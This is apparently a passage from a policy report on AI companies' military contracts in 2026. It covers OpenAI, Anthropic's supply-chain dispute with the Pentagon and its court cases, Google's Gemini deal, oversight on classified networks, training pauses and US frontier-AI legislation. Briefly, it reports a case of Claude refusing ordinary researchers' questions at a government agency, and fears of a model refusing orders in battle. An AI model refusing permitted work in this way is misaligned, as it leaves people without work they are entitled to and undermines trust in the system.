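Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI about its military work. In a reply dated 12 May, OpenAI (2026) argued that AI will be used in conflict anyway, so the question is how to limit the harm. This is a reasonable argument for safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI's models should do any particular job. OpenAI says that it "will" build in technical guardrails, that embedded staff "will" provide oversight, and that it plans to work with the department to correct any forbidden use it finds. The letter gives no example of a use that OpenAI has stopped.

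### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had let US agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

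On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but gave them three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

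The department's most serious complaint was about emergencies. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles would have to ask a private firm for permission. The two sides could have avoided this problem by agreeing on emergency exceptions in advance.

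Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told all military contractors to stop doing business with it. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both declarations, winning one case and losing the other.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the appeals court in Washington sided with the department. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that a model might refuse orders in battle, and cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. The California court had discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That incident is weak evidence about a military model because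 the agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the two laws. One concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the other covers risks from "any person", so the courts could reach opposite results without directly disagreeing about what the statutes mean.

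| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | Against Anthropic, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought it did |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Can Anthropic interfere with the model? | Not once the department has it | Its training could still limit what the model will do |
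| Effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the department keep Anthropic out of its own contracts |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send software updates. But the California court found that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. An update could still introduce an unwanted refusal, but the department would have a chance to find it before approving the model.

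On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

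The parties in these cases accept that the department may buy its AI elsewhere, but they disagree about what further action it may take. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals ruling may turn a tool against hostile suppliers into one against American firms whose restrictions hinder the government. If so, a company that feels morally bound to refuse a use could lose much more than one contract.

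The dispute also disrupted the flow of technical information to the government. The California court's record shows that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Anthropic still briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before the April announcement. Contracts for safety testing should be separate from contracts for military use, so that a dispute over one does not end the other.

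### Google's position

In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone images, after its staff protested. But in April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 700 employees signed a letter against classified work, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

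During the talks, Google proposed to bar Gemini from domestic surveillance and from autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026). The reported contract is softer, stating that the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but giving Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety filters when the government asks. *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (TradingPedia, 2026) describes these terms, relaying a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify.

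The department has since confirmed that Google is one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two researchers' departures in October renewed the argument about oversight. A Google spokesperson says the company still opposes using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, according to TRT Haber's *Pentagon ve Google arasında kritik yapay zeka anlaşması*. If the reported wording is right, Google cannot enforce that position.

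### What the companies can see on classified networks

A limit on use does little if nobody can tell when a user breaks it. The three companies differ in how well they can detect and stop violations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | A finished model, which the department or a contractor then runs | A cloud service with safeguards that OpenAI runs | Gemini on classified networks, with few public details |
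| Can it see the use? | No. It cannot read prompts or the risk scores that a monitor records | It says it can check its red lines, but accepts limited visibility in sensitive settings | Not publicly known |
| Can it stop a use? | No. It cannot alter or shut down the model | It says its safeguards can refuse or limit requests | It reportedly has no veto |
| What can it do about a breach? | Rely on the contract | Seek a remedy with the department or end the contract | Not publicly known |

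The entries for Anthropic are the most reliable, because they rest on evidence that the government did not dispute in court. OpenAI's entries come from its own public statements. The company argues that its arrangement is stronger because its engineers hold clearances and its classifiers keep running. It also says that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. A drone that loses its radio link could not use a cloud model, but one with a good link could take its targets from a model in a data centre.

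Even a company that reads every prompt may not know what the user intends. A request to list the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether the user is planning an air strike or a relief convoy. An engineer with a security clearance might learn the purpose but have no legal way to tell the public. Outsiders struggle to see even the contracts. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

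Inspectors inside the government are therefore better placed to enforce the limits, if they can read and understand the logs. OpenAI's programme for oversight bodies could help them do so. A company can make the inspectors' work easier by building a system that keeps complete records, and can refuse to supply one without them.

### Release, security and pace

For now, the companies mostly decide when to release a model, how well to protect it and how fast to build the next one. The government can intervene, but usually after a company has made its choice. OpenAI has said it would welcome federal testing of advanced models. In October it backed a California requirement for shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The following month, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, a suit the company called unfair.

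A company's own judgment may not be enough to decide how much to spend on security. In the earlier theft example, a spy had a 24 percent chance of stealing the model within nine months. Better security that halves the monthly risk cuts this to about 13 percent. Suppose the security costs $2 billion, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion and the rest of the country another $40 billion. The upgrade reduces the company's expected losses by about $1.1 billion, which is less than it costs, but it reduces the expected losses of the whole country, including the company, by more than $5 billion. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little. The government could fix this by setting a security standard or paying part of the cost.

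It is harder to say how far a company is responsible for the pace of AI development, because one company's restraint may achieve little. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would hold back the main training run of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to work on security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it lets each new frontier model help with research on more capable ones. That could give testers time to find a problem before the model helps to build its successor.

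Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The figure comes from a model, so its exact size deserves little weight. But a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and OpenAI and Google are close behind and have announced no such delay.

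One laboratory's delay may be worthwhile if it prevents a theft or leads to a safer model, since neither benefit depends on what competitors do, but it is a very weak way to give governments more time. A delay by every leading laboratory would presumably do more, but antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to arrange one, and Chinese companies would have to join or agree to stay behind. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement, and companies would then have to supply the records needed to check whether anyone is cheating.

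### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

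These laws mainly require companies to write down their precautions and report their accidents. The laboratory in the submarine case could probably comply with all three laws and still save a rival navy eighteen months.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members were considering in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

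| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Leave out binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when a model harms third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on the growth of capabilities |

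A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

The MONITOR Act would move the final decision on release from the company to the state. The SAFE AI Act would move part of the decision on pace to the state, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also extend legal liability, but apparently not to the international effects of a model that works as intended. For example, if an air force used a model well and frightened a neighbouring country into rearming, the developer would probably not be liable, because it would have caused no unintended action.

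As Transformer describes them, the three proposals regulate developers but do not limit what the armed forces may do with AI. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until Congress passes such legislation, the main new limits will come from private contracts, and the department can choose the supplier that asks for the fewest. Hegseth and Amodei were arguing over questions that legislators had left open. The principle that elected governments should decide therefore supports passing a law as well as denying companies a veto.

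### Who owes what

Each duty below goes to whoever can carry it out and can fairly answer for the result.

| Matter | The laboratory's duty | The government's duty | Shared duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Test honestly, state the conditions and correct mistakes | Name the decision and supply the secret parts of the test | Agree on who checks the results |
| Dangerous findings | Warn those who can defend themselves before telling everyone | Reply quickly and give reasons for any request for secrecy | Set a date for reviewing the secrecy |
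| Military use | Say what the model cannot do reliably, and refuse openly if it will not support a use | Decide when to use force, answer for it and inspect its own use of AI | Settle limits and emergency exceptions in advance |
| Release | Hold a model back until its safeguards work | Set the rules and keep a power to block, with review by a court | Test the model before release |
| Model weights | Protect them and report any theft at once | Warn of spies and set a minimum standard | Rehearse the response to a theft |
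| Pace | Slow down when security or safety work falls behind | Negotiate any wider slowdown, including with rivals | Keep records that inspectors can check |
| Relations with rivals | Avoid publishing details that would foreseeably speed up a weapon | Judge intentions, and decide what to share | Work out which facts would reassure both sides |
| Harm already done | Disclose it and help to repair it | Write the liability law and enforce it | Investigate the cause and publish what is safe to publish |
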